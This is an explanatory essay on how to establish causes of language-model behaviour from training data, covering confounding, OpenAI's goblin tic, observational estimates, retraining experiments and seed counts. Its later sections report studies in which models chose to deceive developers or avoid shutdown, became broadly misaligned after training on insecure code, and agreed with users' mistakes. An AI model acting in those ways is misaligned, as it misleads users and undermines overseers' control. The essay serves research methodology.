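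| Rung | Question | What a positive answer licenses | What it does not license |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do the activations at this layer predict refusal? | One can read refusal off this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does replacing those activations change how often the model refuses? | Changing this layer changes refusal under the conditions tested | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or the change will work against new tricks for getting round refusals |
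| Counterfactual | For one prompt that got a harmful answer, what change would have produced a refusal? | This change would have worked on this prompt | It would work on other prompts |

Evidence for a weaker claim does not justify a stronger one. For example, activations might predict refusal well without contributing to it, because an earlier layer encodes something that affects both.

The ladder also applies to training. If models trained on flattering data tend to agree with mistakes, that is an association. If replacing the flattery with plain text and training again lowers the rate of agreement, that is the result of an intervention, and it supports a general claim about such runs. "This model would have answered Canberra if its training answers had been plain" is a counterfactual about one finished model. A developer who kept the seed, the data and their order can rerun the training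 with one thing changed, whereas doctors can never observe the same patient both with and without a drug.

Ordinary causal verbs make it easy to claim more than the evidence supports without noticing. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. They judged the strength of a claim partly by verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers may use out of habit, so the study measures ambiguous wording more than mistaken belief. But a reader who sees "encodes" in a summary can't tell whether the writer used the word loosely or believed the stronger claim.

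### Rival explanations

When a training property and a behaviour occur together, at least five other explanations need ruling out. In the invented case they would be:

- A bundled property. The answers were also long, and their length did the work.
- A common cause. A rushed team wrote flattering answers and also dropped the examples that taught the model to correct people.
- A tendency already in the base model. The model agreed with mistakes before anybody showed it a flattering answer.
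- An effect of any fine-tuning. Training on recipes would have weakened the habit of correcting users just as much.
- The choice of cases. Somebody noticed a few striking conversations and went looking for more like them.

A common cause can exaggerate an effect or even reverse its apparent direction. Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2026) showed this with artificial languages in *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks*. They generated training text from probabilistic automata, small machines that move between states at random and emit a symbol at each step, to test whether a model learns a symbol better when it occurs more often in the training text. They used the usual approach, which is to sample many machines, generate text from each, count the symbol and compare the counts with the models' errors. They also used a sampling method that forces the text from a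 given machine to contain an exact number of occurrences of the target symbol.

When the researchers controlled how often the target symbols occurred, more occurrences meant lower error. In the uncontrolled data, error rose with the count, peaked near 250 occurrences and then fell. The machines that naturally produced few target symbols were also easier to learn, which is why low counts came with low error. Someone who saw only the uncontrolled data might have concluded that more occurrences make a model worse. These are tiny languages, and nobody knows how often real training data contains such misleading patterns. The researchers could detect the reversal only because they could set the count themselves, which people studying ordinary text usually can't do.

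One way to control for both the base model's existing tendencies and the effects of training as such is to train a version of the model with random rewards. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning experiment that includes such a version, trained on the same data for the same number of steps. Earlier work had found that random rewards could recover most of the improvement that real rewards produced in the same family of models, so the researchers committed in advance to withdrawing any result that the random version matched. They count such a result as elicitation, meaning that training brought out something the model could already do.

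A pre-existing tendency does not rule out a causal effect. If the base model accepts 10% of mistakes and the fine-tuned model accepts 40%, the tendency accounts for only the original 10%, leaving the 30-point increase unexplained.

The choice of cases matters most when there are many behaviours to choose from. If a developer compares how often two models use each of 1,000 phrases, about ten will pass a one-in-a-hundred significance test by chance. Measuring those ten again in fresh conversations will weed out most of the flukes, but it will not rule out the other four explanations.

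### OpenAI's goblins

In late 2025 and early 2026, OpenAI's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward used in training the "Nerdy" personality, a style that ChatGPT users could select. The account is unusually candid and relies mostly on observation, so it is a good test of the list.

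After the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include the word "goblin". Its use in ChatGPT had risen by 175%, and the use of "gremlin" by 52%. Selection was then a serious alternative explanation, since a researcher had picked the words after noticing them. It is much weaker now, because OpenAI and its users noticed a bigger increase with GPT-5.4, and a chance increase is unlikely to recur. The timing is still a problem, because OpenAI says the habit may have started before GPT-5.1. If it also started before the Nerdy reward, the reward could have amplified it but not created it.

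The analysis of GPT-5.4 found that the Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Dividing each share of mentions by the matching share of responses gives the rate relative to ChatGPT's average:

Nerdy: 66.7 ÷ 2.5 ≈ 26.7

Everything else: 33.3 ÷ 97.5 ≈ 0.342

26.7 ÷ 0.342 ≈ 78

So Nerdy responses contained, on average, about 78 times as many goblin mentions as other responses. OpenAI rightly argues that a general internet fashion for goblins would have spread more evenly. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap this large either.

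But the figure only shows where the goblins appeared, and Nerdy responses differed from others in several ways. They came from a model whose system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the conversation, told it to be playful and to enjoy the world's strangeness. OpenAI grants that this partly explains the behaviour. People who choose a nerdy personality may also ask more questions about fantasy games. Either the prompt or the questions could produce a large gap even if no reward had favoured goblins. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* nevertheless reported that the personality "drove" 66.7% of the mentions, which presents an association as a cause.

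When OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, goblin mentions in GPT-5.4's responses dropped. This comes closer to an intervention, but it changed how people used a finished model, not how it was trained. The drop supports the claim that the Nerdy setting triggered many of the goblin mentions, though it does not show why the model responded to that setting with goblins in particular.

The reward audit provides better evidence about training. OpenAI compared answers the model wrote during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. The Nerdy reward scored the answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. Comparing answers to the same task rules out one rival explanation, that the scores differed because some questions were about fantasy. Reinforcement learning with such a reward should make the model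 mention goblins more often.

The strength of this evidence depends partly on the number of datasets. If there were 21 and 16 leaned towards creatures, a reward that favoured neither direction would lean that way in 16 or more about once in 75 tries, assuming the datasets were independent and equally likely to lean either way. That would be weaker evidence if OpenAI had examined dozens of rewards and picked the one that stood out. With hundreds of datasets and a similar proportion, we could ignore chance.

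Whatever the audit finds, it cannot rule out a bundled property. Answers that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways, and the reward may have favoured the playfulness. The reward would still have caused the goblins, but "it rewarded creature words" would be too narrow a description, just as "it rewarded 'Great question!'" might be too narrow for a reward that favoured flattery. OpenAI did find related tics, including raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most uses of "frog" turned out to be legitimate, so a word count can overstate a tic. One could check whether the reward favoured the word itself by replacing "goblin" with a duller noun in the same answers and scoring them again.

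The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so OpenAI still had to explain why the model mentioned goblins without it. OpenAI measured how often the model mentioned them during training, with and without the prompt, and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. It concluded that the evidence as a whole suggests transfer, meaning that the model learned the habit in one setting and also showed it in others.

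This is the weakest step. Transfer would produce a parallel rise, but so would anything in training that made creature words more common everywhere, such as a different reward or a batch of example answers that often mentioned goblins. "Nearly the same relative proportion" could also describe very different absolute changes, such as a rise from 1% to 3% of answers with the prompt and from 0.01% to 0.03% without it.

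OpenAI suggests that the habit could have spread through a loop. Training rewarded some playful answers that contained goblins, the model then wrote more such answers, and some of its answers became examples for later supervised fine-tuning. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing the two words. GPT-5.5 also never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Both findings fit the proposed loop, and the second makes the prompt an unlikely explanation for GPT-5.5's goblins. But the fine-tuning examples alone might have been enough to sustain the habit, whatever first put goblins into them.

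The remedy can't separate these possibilities. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data together, so if later models mention fewer goblins, either change could be responsible. Filtering would probably reduce the mentions whatever had originally caused them. OpenAI reported no matched retraining, in which one run keeps the reward and another drops it while everything else stays the same. (*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes a later experiment that trained a goblin habit into a model on purpose and tested it under other system prompts.)

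The reward very probably contributed to the goblins in Nerdy responses, because the audit found that it gave higher scores to responses mentioning creatures, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. It is reasonable to guess that the reward also caused most of the goblins elsewhere. A testable version of that guess is that training with this reward, rather than one that ignored creature mentions, raised the rate of goblin mentions in answers without the Nerdy prompt. A common cause or other post-training could also explain that rise.

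### Causal estimates from observational data

Retraining a large model can cost far more than an investigation is worth, and outsiders often can't do it. Statisticians have developed methods for estimating causal effects from observational data, each of which relies on an assumption in place of an experiment. Researchers have applied several of these methods to language models.

The most direct approach is to adjust for a common cause. Imagine a survey of 100 fine-tuned models, half of them from careful teams and half from careless ones. Ten of the careful teams and 40 of the careless teams used flattering data. Models from careful teams accept 10% of mistakes and models from careless teams accept 30%, with or without flattery. The flattering group then averages 26% and the plain group 14%, a gap of 12 points that flattery did nothing to produce. Comparing careful teams with careful teams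 and careless with careless makes the gap disappear. In Pearl's notation, where do(X) means that somebody sets X rather than merely observing it, the adjustment is

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, Z = z) × P(Z = z)

Here X is flattery, Y is agreement and Z is the kind of team. The formula takes the rate of agreement within each kind of team and averages these rates, weighting each by how common that kind is overall rather than among teams that use flattering data.

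Elazar, Kassner and colleagues used this method to study where models get their facts in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (2022). They gave 32 models, including the early language model BERT, sentences with a missing word, such as one about Barack Obama's birthplace. They suspected that a model might fill in whichever place appeared most often with Obama's name in its training text, regardless of the sentence's meaning.

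The researchers first drew a graph of which variables they thought influenced which others, and used it to decide what to adjust for. To test whether a word's association with a name affected the prediction, they compared the word that occurred most often with a given name to the runner-up for the same name and sentence, adjusting for how often the pairs occurred together. They also included sentences that called for a different answer of the same type, such as a place where somebody had not been born. For the smaller version of BERT, occurring most often with the name raised a word's chance of being predicted by an estimated 18.54 percentage points. Occurring most often with the sentence pattern raised it by 12.42 points, and having the exact sentence in the training text raised it by only 2.95.

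These estimates are causal only if the graph includes everything that affects both the training statistic and the prediction. Elazar and colleagues call this assumption strong and untestable, and they left it to later work to estimate how much a hidden cause could distort the results. One possible hidden cause is an Italian name, which might lead a model to guess Rome whatever it had read about that person. People with Italian names probably also appear alongside Rome more often. Nadkarni and colleagues later tested the link between co-occurrence and factual knowledge by editing documents and retraining.

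Difference-in-differences needs a weaker assumption. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, used it to measure memorisation, which they define as the effect of training on a passage on the model's ability to predict that same passage. A model's predictions improve during training even on passages it has never seen, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate the effect. The method subtracts the general improvement:

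effect = (change on trained passages) − (change on held-out passages)

Suppose a model trains on a set of passages and the log-probability it gives them rises from −100 to −80, while the log-probability it gives held-out passages rises from −102 to −90. The trained passages improved by 20 and the others by 12, so the estimated effect of training on them is 8. The two groups can start at different levels, but the method assumes that they follow parallel trends, meaning that the trained passages would also have improved by 12 if the model had never trained on them. It also assumes that training on a passage has no effect before it happens.

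Both assumptions are fairly safe here, because developers usually shuffle their data, which makes the order in which a model sees passages more or less random. Lesci and colleagues applied the method to Pythia, a family of eight models with public data and checkpoints, using about 14,300 training passages and 2,000 held-out ones. Larger models memorised more and for longer, while the smallest showed no lasting memorisation. Many passages had no detectable effect by the end of the first pass through the data, and those seen last had the largest effect. The estimates are averages over groups of passages, but each describes one model trained on one data order. Averaging over repeated training runs with different seeds would have removed what was specific to that model and order.

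Difference in differences works less well for a behaviour that can spread from the trained group to the comparison group. In the goblin data, answers with the Nerdy prompt can be treated as the trained group and answers without it as the comparison. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both, so the difference in differences is close to zero on a proportional scale. The reward could still have had an effect. If OpenAI is right about transfer, the reward raised mentions in both groups, and the subtraction removed the effect it was meant to measure. Agreement with mistakes has the same problem, because once flattering data has changed the model's weights, there may be no type of question that is certain to be unaffected.

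Regression discontinuity estimates an effect by comparing cases just either side of an arbitrary cutoff. In *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025) applied it to the vocabulary of tokens into which a program splits text before a model reads it. A common way to build a vocabulary is to add candidate tokens in order of rank and stop at a chosen number, such as 32,000. Candidates just before and just after the cutoff should be nearly alike, except that the model reads one as a single token and the other in pieces. If the vocabulary had no effect, the model's predictions should therefore change smoothly across the cutoff. Lesci and colleagues instead found a jump. They estimated that having its own token made a string of characters about 17 times as probable in a model with 57 million parameters, and about 2.7 times as probable in one with 850 million.

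Strictly, the estimate holds only for tokens near the cutoff, but Lesci and colleagues think it extends further because the trend on either side was fairly flat. If a filter had kept every training answer scoring above some threshold, a developer could use the same design by comparing the model's predictions on answers that narrowly passed with its predictions on those that narrowly failed. This would measure how well the model learned the borderline answers. It would not show whether flattery in the training answers made the model agree that Sydney is the capital of Australia, because all the answers that passed the filter helped to train the same model.

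## Changing the property and training again

The most direct way to test whether a property of training caused a behaviour is to change the property, train again and see whether the behaviour changes. An experimenter who removes praise from a dataset, for example, knows why it is missing, so the comparison doesn't depend on identifying everything that could have caused both the property and the behaviour. But an edit that removes one property usually changes others too, and two training runs can differ by chance.

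### The procedure

Nadkarni and colleagues set out a procedure for pretraining, where repeating the whole run would usually cost too much. It requires the original data in their original order, and checkpoints that include the optimiser state, a record of recent gradients that the training program uses to set its next step. There are five steps:

1. Choose test items that show the behaviour. To study how models learn facts, the researchers took questions that a model first answered correctly at one checkpoint and still answered correctly at later ones, which excludes many lucky guesses.
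2. Match training documents to those items with a rule that expresses the hypothesis. If models learn that Paris is the capital of France from documents that name both, the rule selects every document that names both. (Influence estimates could also pick the documents.)
3. Edit or replace the matching documents and leave the rest as they were.
4. Load the checkpoint from just before those documents and train on the changed data, with the same optimiser state, step sizes and order.
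5. Train from the same checkpoint on the original data too, and compare the two models on the chosen items.

The effect is a difference in whatever measures the behaviour:

effect = (accuracy after training on the changed data) − (accuracy after retraining on the original data)

Retraining on the original data shows how much a model's results vary when the data stays the same. Nadkarni and colleagues got different results even when they repeated exactly the same stretch of training, which they attribute to noise from spreading the work across many processors. They had also chosen only questions that the original run answered correctly, partly by luck, so a rerun would be expected to score lower. In their study of exam-style questions, reruns on unchanged data answered only 78% to 90% of the chosen questions correctly. In one case, accuracy after changing the data was 30 points lower than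 in the reruns, but about 49 points lower than in the original run. The extra 19 points had nothing to do with the change.

Fine-tuning is often short enough to repeat in full. The developer in the invented case could rewrite all 1,000 answers to remove the praise, then train one copy of the original chat model on the rewritten answers and another on the flattering ones.

### Facts, pronouns and exam questions

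Nadkarni and colleagues first tested whether models learn a fact from documents that mention both of its halves, such as "Paris" and "France". They retrained two OLMo 2 models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, each over two short stretches of early pretraining, five times for each version of the data. As a baseline, they calculated the accuracy of always giving the most common answer to each type of question.

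They then used the same procedure on gender bias and exam-style questions, with three runs for each version. The table shows how much text each change affected.

| Change to the data | Documents changed | Tokens changed | Result on the chosen items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace documents that name both halves of a fact | 0.5–4.7% | 1.0–8.5% | Accuracy fell, but stayed 30.7–66.5 points above the baseline |
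| Replace documents that name either half | 17.3–43.7% | 28.2–53.4% | The change suppressed learning completely |
| Swap pronouns in documents that name a stereotyped profession | 4.5–12.1% | 0.4–0.7% | Gender bias fell |
| Replace the 1,000 best keyword matches for each exam question | 3.8–21.3% | 5.1–26.0% | Accuracy fell by 12.7–41.5 points |
| Replace the 1,000 best matches by meaning | 3.5–14.4% | 3.2–14.3% | Accuracy fell by 3.8–30.4 points |

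If models learned these facts only from recent documents that named both halves, replacing those documents should have brought accuracy down to the baseline. Accuracy stayed far above it, so these documents caused some of the learning but not all of it. The models may also have learned from earlier documents, or by connecting documents that each contained part of the fact. In the reverse experiment, the researchers moved documents that named both halves into an earlier stretch of training, and the models likewise learned more of the facts early, but not all.

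Replacing every document that named either half removed the learning, but in two of the four stretches of training it also changed more than half of the text. Such a large change might damage a model's knowledge in general, so the researchers tested the models on control items, all the facts they had not targeted, and found little change. General damage is therefore an unlikely explanation, although a control item can reveal damage only if the model had a fair chance of answering it correctly beforehand.

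The pronoun study asked the model which of two workers a pronoun in a sentence referred to. The researchers chose pairs of sentences in which the model was right when the pronoun fitted a stereotype about the profession and wrong when it did not. They then swapped the gender of the stereotypical pronouns in training documents that named those professions. The bias fell in both models, for professions stereotyped as male and as female. However, each test had only 18 to 91 pairs, and the researchers made the swaps regardless of whom the pronouns referred to, which also changed how common "she" and "he" were overall. Swapping the same number of pronouns in documents about other subjects would show whether the link with the profession mattered.

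For the exam questions, the researchers could not search for two names, so they searched by keyword and by a neural network's estimate of similarity in meaning. Replacing the keyword matches had the larger effect in every comparison. GPT-5 judged that between 9.8% and 61.3% of sampled matches contained enough information to answer the question, depending on the dataset and method. Many of the replaced documents were therefore irrelevant, and some relevant ones probably stayed in, so the results may understate how much the models learned from documents that state the answer.

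These experiments all cover short stretches of early training, so they don't show what the finished model would have known. A model that hadn't learned a fact by step 3,000 could still learn it later.

### What else an edit changes

Editing a few words comes closest to changing one property alone, but the edit may be too small to have an effect. It can also change other properties. For example, cutting the praise from an answer also makes it shorter.

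Replacing a whole document also changes its subject and style. Nadkarni and colleagues kept the amount of text almost constant, with over 96% of the replacements having exactly as many tokens as the originals. They also tried replacements that expressed the same type of fact about other names, such as a different country and its capital. These had a similar effect to unrelated replacements, which suggests that the particular pair of names mattered, not the general topic. The choice of replacement matters just as much in fine-tuning, including in experiments on emergent misalignment.

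Deleting documents gives the model less training and makes it see later documents earlier. Large deletions also change which words and subjects are common. Nadkarni and colleagues cite an earlier study that removed 30% of a pretraining dataset to eliminate certain pairs of terms, and it would be hard to know what else was lost in the process.

If a developer adds flattery to a plain dataset and the model trained on it starts agreeing with mistakes, then flattery can cause agreement. But the original model's agreement may still have come from something else, such as the long answers in its training data. Removing the flattery from the original data and training again tests whether the agreement depended on it.

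Changing a property in both directions gives stronger evidence. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) tests the theory that speakers learn to avoid a phrasing, such as "explain me this", because they keep hearing an alternative where it could have appeared. The researchers fine-tuned a small model, GPT-2, on data in which they strengthened, weakened or reversed this pattern, and on a control version, using five seeds for each. On average, the model's preference shifted by +0.73 when they strengthened the pattern, −0.43 when they weakened it and −0.29 when they reversed it, but by only +0.03 in the control. The direction was as predicted in every seed. A general effect of fine-tuning would be unlikely to raise the preference in one version and lower it in two others.

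In *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, Schulz (2026) trained pairs of identical models. One model's rewards depended on its answers, while its twin got the same rewards whatever it answered. In every pair, the model with control over its rewards later learned a new task faster. The amount of reward can't explain this because it was the same for both. But control also changed how the models answered, so the twins had practised different answers.

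Such a difference is a flaw in the experiment only if it results from the way someone changed the property, rather than from the property itself. If deleting the praise also makes the answers shorter, the change in length is a side effect of the edit, and the developer should correct it. But practising different answers may be how control has its effect, so removing that difference could remove the effect too.

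### When nothing changes

A property with only a partial effect is still one of the causes. If the behaviour stays the same, the result is harder to interpret, because the property may have had no effect or there may be another explanation.

One is redundancy, where something else in training would have produced the behaviour anyway, as in the earlier cases of overdetermination and pre-emption. That other cause may be in a different stage of training. For example, a developer might remove all the praise from 1,000 fine-tuning answers when the model had already learned to connect praise with agreement from millions of web pages.

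The intervention may also have been too weak. The matching rule may have missed most of the relevant documents, the edit may have left much of the property in place, or the retraining may have been too short. Counting the praise left in the edited answers would show whether the edit removed enough of it. More generally, the developer can try a stronger version of the change. In the study of facts, replacing documents that named both halves left much of the learning intact, while replacing every document that named either half removed it. If the smaller change had had no effect, the larger one would still have shown that the learning depended on documents naming at least one half.

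The developer can test for redundancy by removing flattery and length together, or by adding each separately to data that contain neither. It also helps to include a change that should certainly have an effect, such as training on answers that openly agree with mistakes. If that has no measurable effect, the experiment could not have detected the effect of flattery either.

Finally, the experiment may have had too few runs. Suppose that removing the praise lowers the rate of accepted mistakes by 1 percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from a 4-point rise to a 6-point fall. The developer can't conclude that praise is harmless, because the results are consistent with a 5-point fall. If the interval ran from no change to a 2-point fall, they could rule out an effect that large.

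### Dividing an effect between two properties

Suppose the developer now trains models on all four combinations of length and tone. In these invented results, the figures are the percentage of users' mistakes that the models accept, averaged over several seeds:

| | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4% | 6% |
| Flattering | 31% | 34% |

Flattery raises the rate by 31 − 4 = 27 points when the answers are short and by 34 − 6 = 28 points when they are long, an average of 27.5 points. Length raises the rate by 6 − 4 = 2 points in plain answers and by 34 − 31 = 3 points in flattering ones, an average of 2.5 points. The interaction, which is how much the effect of one property depends on the other, is 28 − 27 = 1 point, or equally 3 − 2 = 1 point. The two properties therefore act almost independently.

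A developer who had trained only on long, flattering answers and on short, plain ones would know that the rates were 34% and 4%. That gives a gap of 30 points, but no way to divide it. To see why, let *f* be the unknown rate for short, flattering answers and *l* the unknown rate for long, plain ones. The average effects are then

flattery: [(*f* − 4) + (34 − *l*)] ÷ 2 = 15 + (*f* − *l*) ÷ 2

length: [(*l* − 4) + (34 − *f*)] ÷ 2 = 15 − (*f* − *l*) ÷ 2

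These add up to 30 whatever *f* and *l* are. With *f* at 31 and *l* at 6, flattery accounts for 27.5 points. If the two values were swapped, length would account for 27.5 points, and the developer's two models would still give the same results.

Average effects can mislead when the interaction is large. If the rate were 34% for long, flattering answers and 4% in the other three cases, each property would have an average effect of 15 points, although neither would do anything without the other. Reporting all four rates is better in that case.

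### How many runs a claim needs

A general claim needs several training runs, and testing one model on more questions can't replace them. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) follows this rule by counting each seed's run as one unit and treating the checkpoints within a run as repeated measurements of that unit.

The random seed can affect a model's behaviour more than the training data does. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025), accuracy on the three most variable tasks had a standard deviation of roughly 3.5 to 4.3 points across five fine-tuning seeds. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, the variation between seeds exceeded the effect of every change to the data or training recipe that the study tested. That variation also depended on what was measured, so a developer can't use the noise in one behaviour to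 estimate the noise in another. Over the same three seeds, the share of answers that lacked the required final line ranged from 3% to 41%, while the models always reasoned in Greek, as intended.

Using the same seed in both versions may not help much. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) describes training small networks that were identical except for one weight, which differed by the smallest amount the computer could store. The trained models varied about as much as they did when the researchers changed any other source of randomness. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found that the final loss of language models with 300 million parameters varied about as much when one source of randomness changed as when two did. Its standard deviation was 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both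 did.

Removing praise from the training answers changes far more than one bit, so it may also set off this kind of random variation. This complicates claims about a single released model. If a rerun without praise gives a different answer about Australia, a trivial edit might have changed the answer too. The developer could check by rerunning the training with a few trivial edits, such as a corrected comma.

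The number of runs depends on the size of the effect compared with the noise. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends a small pilot, of perhaps ten seeds, to estimate the noise, and deciding on the smallest effect worth detecting. For two separate groups of runs, a common approximation is

runs in each group ≈ 16 × (*s* ÷ Δ)²

where *s* is the standard deviation between seeds and Δ is the smallest effect that matters. This gives about an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size at the usual 5% significance level. If *s* is 4 points, detecting a 5-point effect takes about 10 runs in each group, and detecting a 2.5-point effect takes about 41.

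For large effects the formula can suggest a single run, which is too few because it leaves no way to estimate the noise. Even three may not be enough. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compared two versions of a model with three seeds each, using a test based only on the ranking of the results. Six runs can be split between two versions, three to each, in 20 ways, and in two of these every run of one version beats every run of the other. The lowest possible p-value is therefore 2 ÷ 20 = 0.10, which is what the study got on every measure. With four runs of each version, the minimum falls to about 0.03.

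With too few seeds, a real difference can go undetected. In one noisy test, *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) found no significant difference between its training method and four alternatives with five seeds. With fifteen seeds, the method differed clearly from all four. The researchers estimated that if the alternatives' worst results were 1.5 times as bad as the method's, five seeds would detect the difference 33% of the time, ten seeds 69% and fifteen 84%.

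In the example with four combinations, every run contributes to the estimates for both flattery and length. With five seeds for each combination and a standard deviation of 4 points, each average effect has a standard error of about 1.8 points. The 27.5-point effect of flattery would be obvious, but the 2.5-point effect of length could easily be due to chance. Detecting it reliably would take about 20 seeds for each combination, or 80 runs. The interaction has twice the standard error, so detecting a 1-point interaction would take around 500 seeds for each combination, which few developers would think worth the cost.

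### Changing what a model reads about AI

Pretraining data contains a lot of text about AI, including science fiction about machines that turn on their makers. Some researchers suspect that this text makes models behave badly when told they are AI assistants. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Alignment Pretraining* by pretraining 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens each and varying the text about AI.

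The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they used a list of terms to filter out documents about AI, roughly 9% of the pretraining data, and repeated other documents to replace them. They trained two more on ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents, which described AIs behaving badly for one model and well for the other. They then gave each model 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. The misalignment rate is the share of scenarios in which the model picked the misaligned action.

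The artificial documents were written to match 2,671 of the scenarios. The model trained on ordinary text had a misalignment rate of 45% on those scenarios and 40% on the others. With text about AI filtered out, the rates were 31% and 22%. With added documents about bad AIs they were 51% and 40%, and with added documents about good AIs they were 9% and 6%. The documents about good AIs therefore did more than teach the model the answers to particular questions, since they also lowered the rate on scenarios they weren't written to match.

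The researchers also trained a model with both the filter and the good documents, which completes a set of four. These are the rates on the matched scenarios:

| | No added documents | Documents about good AIs added |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 44.7% | 9.2% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 30.9% | 4.2% |

On average, adding the documents lowered the rate of misaligned choices by 31.1 points, and filtering lowered it by 9.4. Whether the two changes weaken or reinforce each other depends on whether their effects are measured in points or as proportions, as often happens when rates get close to zero. Filtering lowered the rate by 13.8 points without the added documents and by only 5.0 with them, which suggests that each change makes the other less useful. As a proportion, filtering removed 31% of the misaligned choices without the documents and 54% with them, which suggests the opposite.

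The researchers did only one run of each kind because each took about 20,000 hours of processor time. The published error bars show variation across eight wordings of the questions, not across seeds. Still, chance is unlikely to explain the effect of the good documents. The researchers added such documents throughout training, only in its last tenth, or only at the very end, each with and without the filter, and all six resulting models had rates below 10%. The rise from 45% to 51% with the bad documents is much weaker evidence, especially since it disappeared on the other scenarios.

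The effect of the bad documents also depended on when they were added to training. When the researchers added them only at the very end, the rate rose to 74%. The researchers then gave all the models the same post-training and told them to be helpful, honest and harmless. After that, the rate was 21% for the model trained on bad documents throughout, 34% for the model trained on ordinary text, and 43% for the model given bad documents only at the end. So documents about bad AIs don't make models more misaligned under every training schedule.

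It is also unclear which property of the good documents mattered. They discussed high-stakes decisions directly and often explained why the AI had rejected the misaligned option. When the researchers instead added stories with kind AI companions, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn*, the results were much worse, so "positive text about AI" is too broad a description of the cause. The filter's effect is similarly hard to attribute, because it removed neutral discussion of AI as well as frightening stories.

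OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a follow-up on a model about the size of its o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of the good documents, another on 230,000 of the bad ones, and a third on neither. All three then had reasoning training but no safety training. On the original scenarios, the copies ranked in the expected order, with smaller gaps. But on five of seven tests of ordinary conversation, the copies trained on good and bad documents had similar scores, and each scored higher on one of the other two. Both did at least as well as the third copy. On tests in which the model acted as an agent, such as impossible coding tasks that tempt it to cheat, all three had similar average scores.

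OpenAI suggests that the documents may have helped by making the subject of alignment more prominent, whether the AIs in them behaved well or badly. It also acknowledges that 340 million tokens may have been too few to produce the intended effect. The comparison between good and bad documents is well matched, and it gives little support to the idea that the AIs' good behaviour caused the improvement in conversation. The comparison with the third copy is weaker because that copy had no extra documents. Training another copy on the same amount of text about a different subject would show whether the subject mattered or any extra training would have helped.

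## Choosing controls when properties come bundled

A matched control is a comparison training set or run that differs from the original only in the property under test. When properties come bundled, researchers often need several controls, because each one removes a different property.

Research on emergent misalignment shows how much the choice of control can change a conclusion. Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Its discoverers released their first results in February 2025. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) summarises those results and adds new experiments.

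### Insecure code and its first controls

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no comment or warning. In one example, a user wants a function that copies a file, and the code also lets everyone on the computer alter the copy. The requests never mentioned security, so the model was trained to give flawed code to people who hadn't asked for it.

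After this training, the model wrote insecure code in more than 80% of held-out coding tasks. It also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight such questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o and about 50% for GPT-4.1 after fine-tuning. GPT-4o also scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. By the usual thresholds, an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

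The original GPT-4o is a weak control because it had no further training. The 20-point difference could come from fine-tuning of any kind, from training on code, from the flaws, or from what the flaws suggest about whoever wrote them. Betley and colleagues therefore trained three more kinds of model, none of which became misaligned in a similar way.

| Training data | What differs from the insecure-code set | Explanation that the result counts against |
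|---|---|---|
| Secure code | The answers have no flaws | Any fine-tuning on code would do it |
| Answers that comply with harmful requests | The model learns to stop refusing | Losing the habit of refusal would do it |
| The same insecure code, requested for a purpose such as teaching | The user asks for the flaws | Flawed code would do it whatever the request |

The second control differs from the original data in almost every way, so it is hardly a matched control. It is still informative because it shows that compliance with harmful requests and broad misalignment can each occur without the other. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did so without becoming broadly misaligned, while models trained on insecure code usually still refused such requests.

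The teaching control used the same code, which led Betley and colleagues to suggest, as their main hypothesis, that the assistant's apparent intent explained the difference in behaviour. An assistant seems malicious when it gives a flawed program to an unsuspecting user, but helpful when it gives the program to a teacher who asked for it.

The secure-code control also helped show when the flaws in the insecure code began to have an effect. Betley and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, on secure and insecure code with several seeds and tested it every 10 steps. At first, the models' probabilities of misaligned choices changed quickly in both groups. The groups separated only after about 40 steps. Without the secure-code models, a researcher might have attributed the early change to the flaws too.

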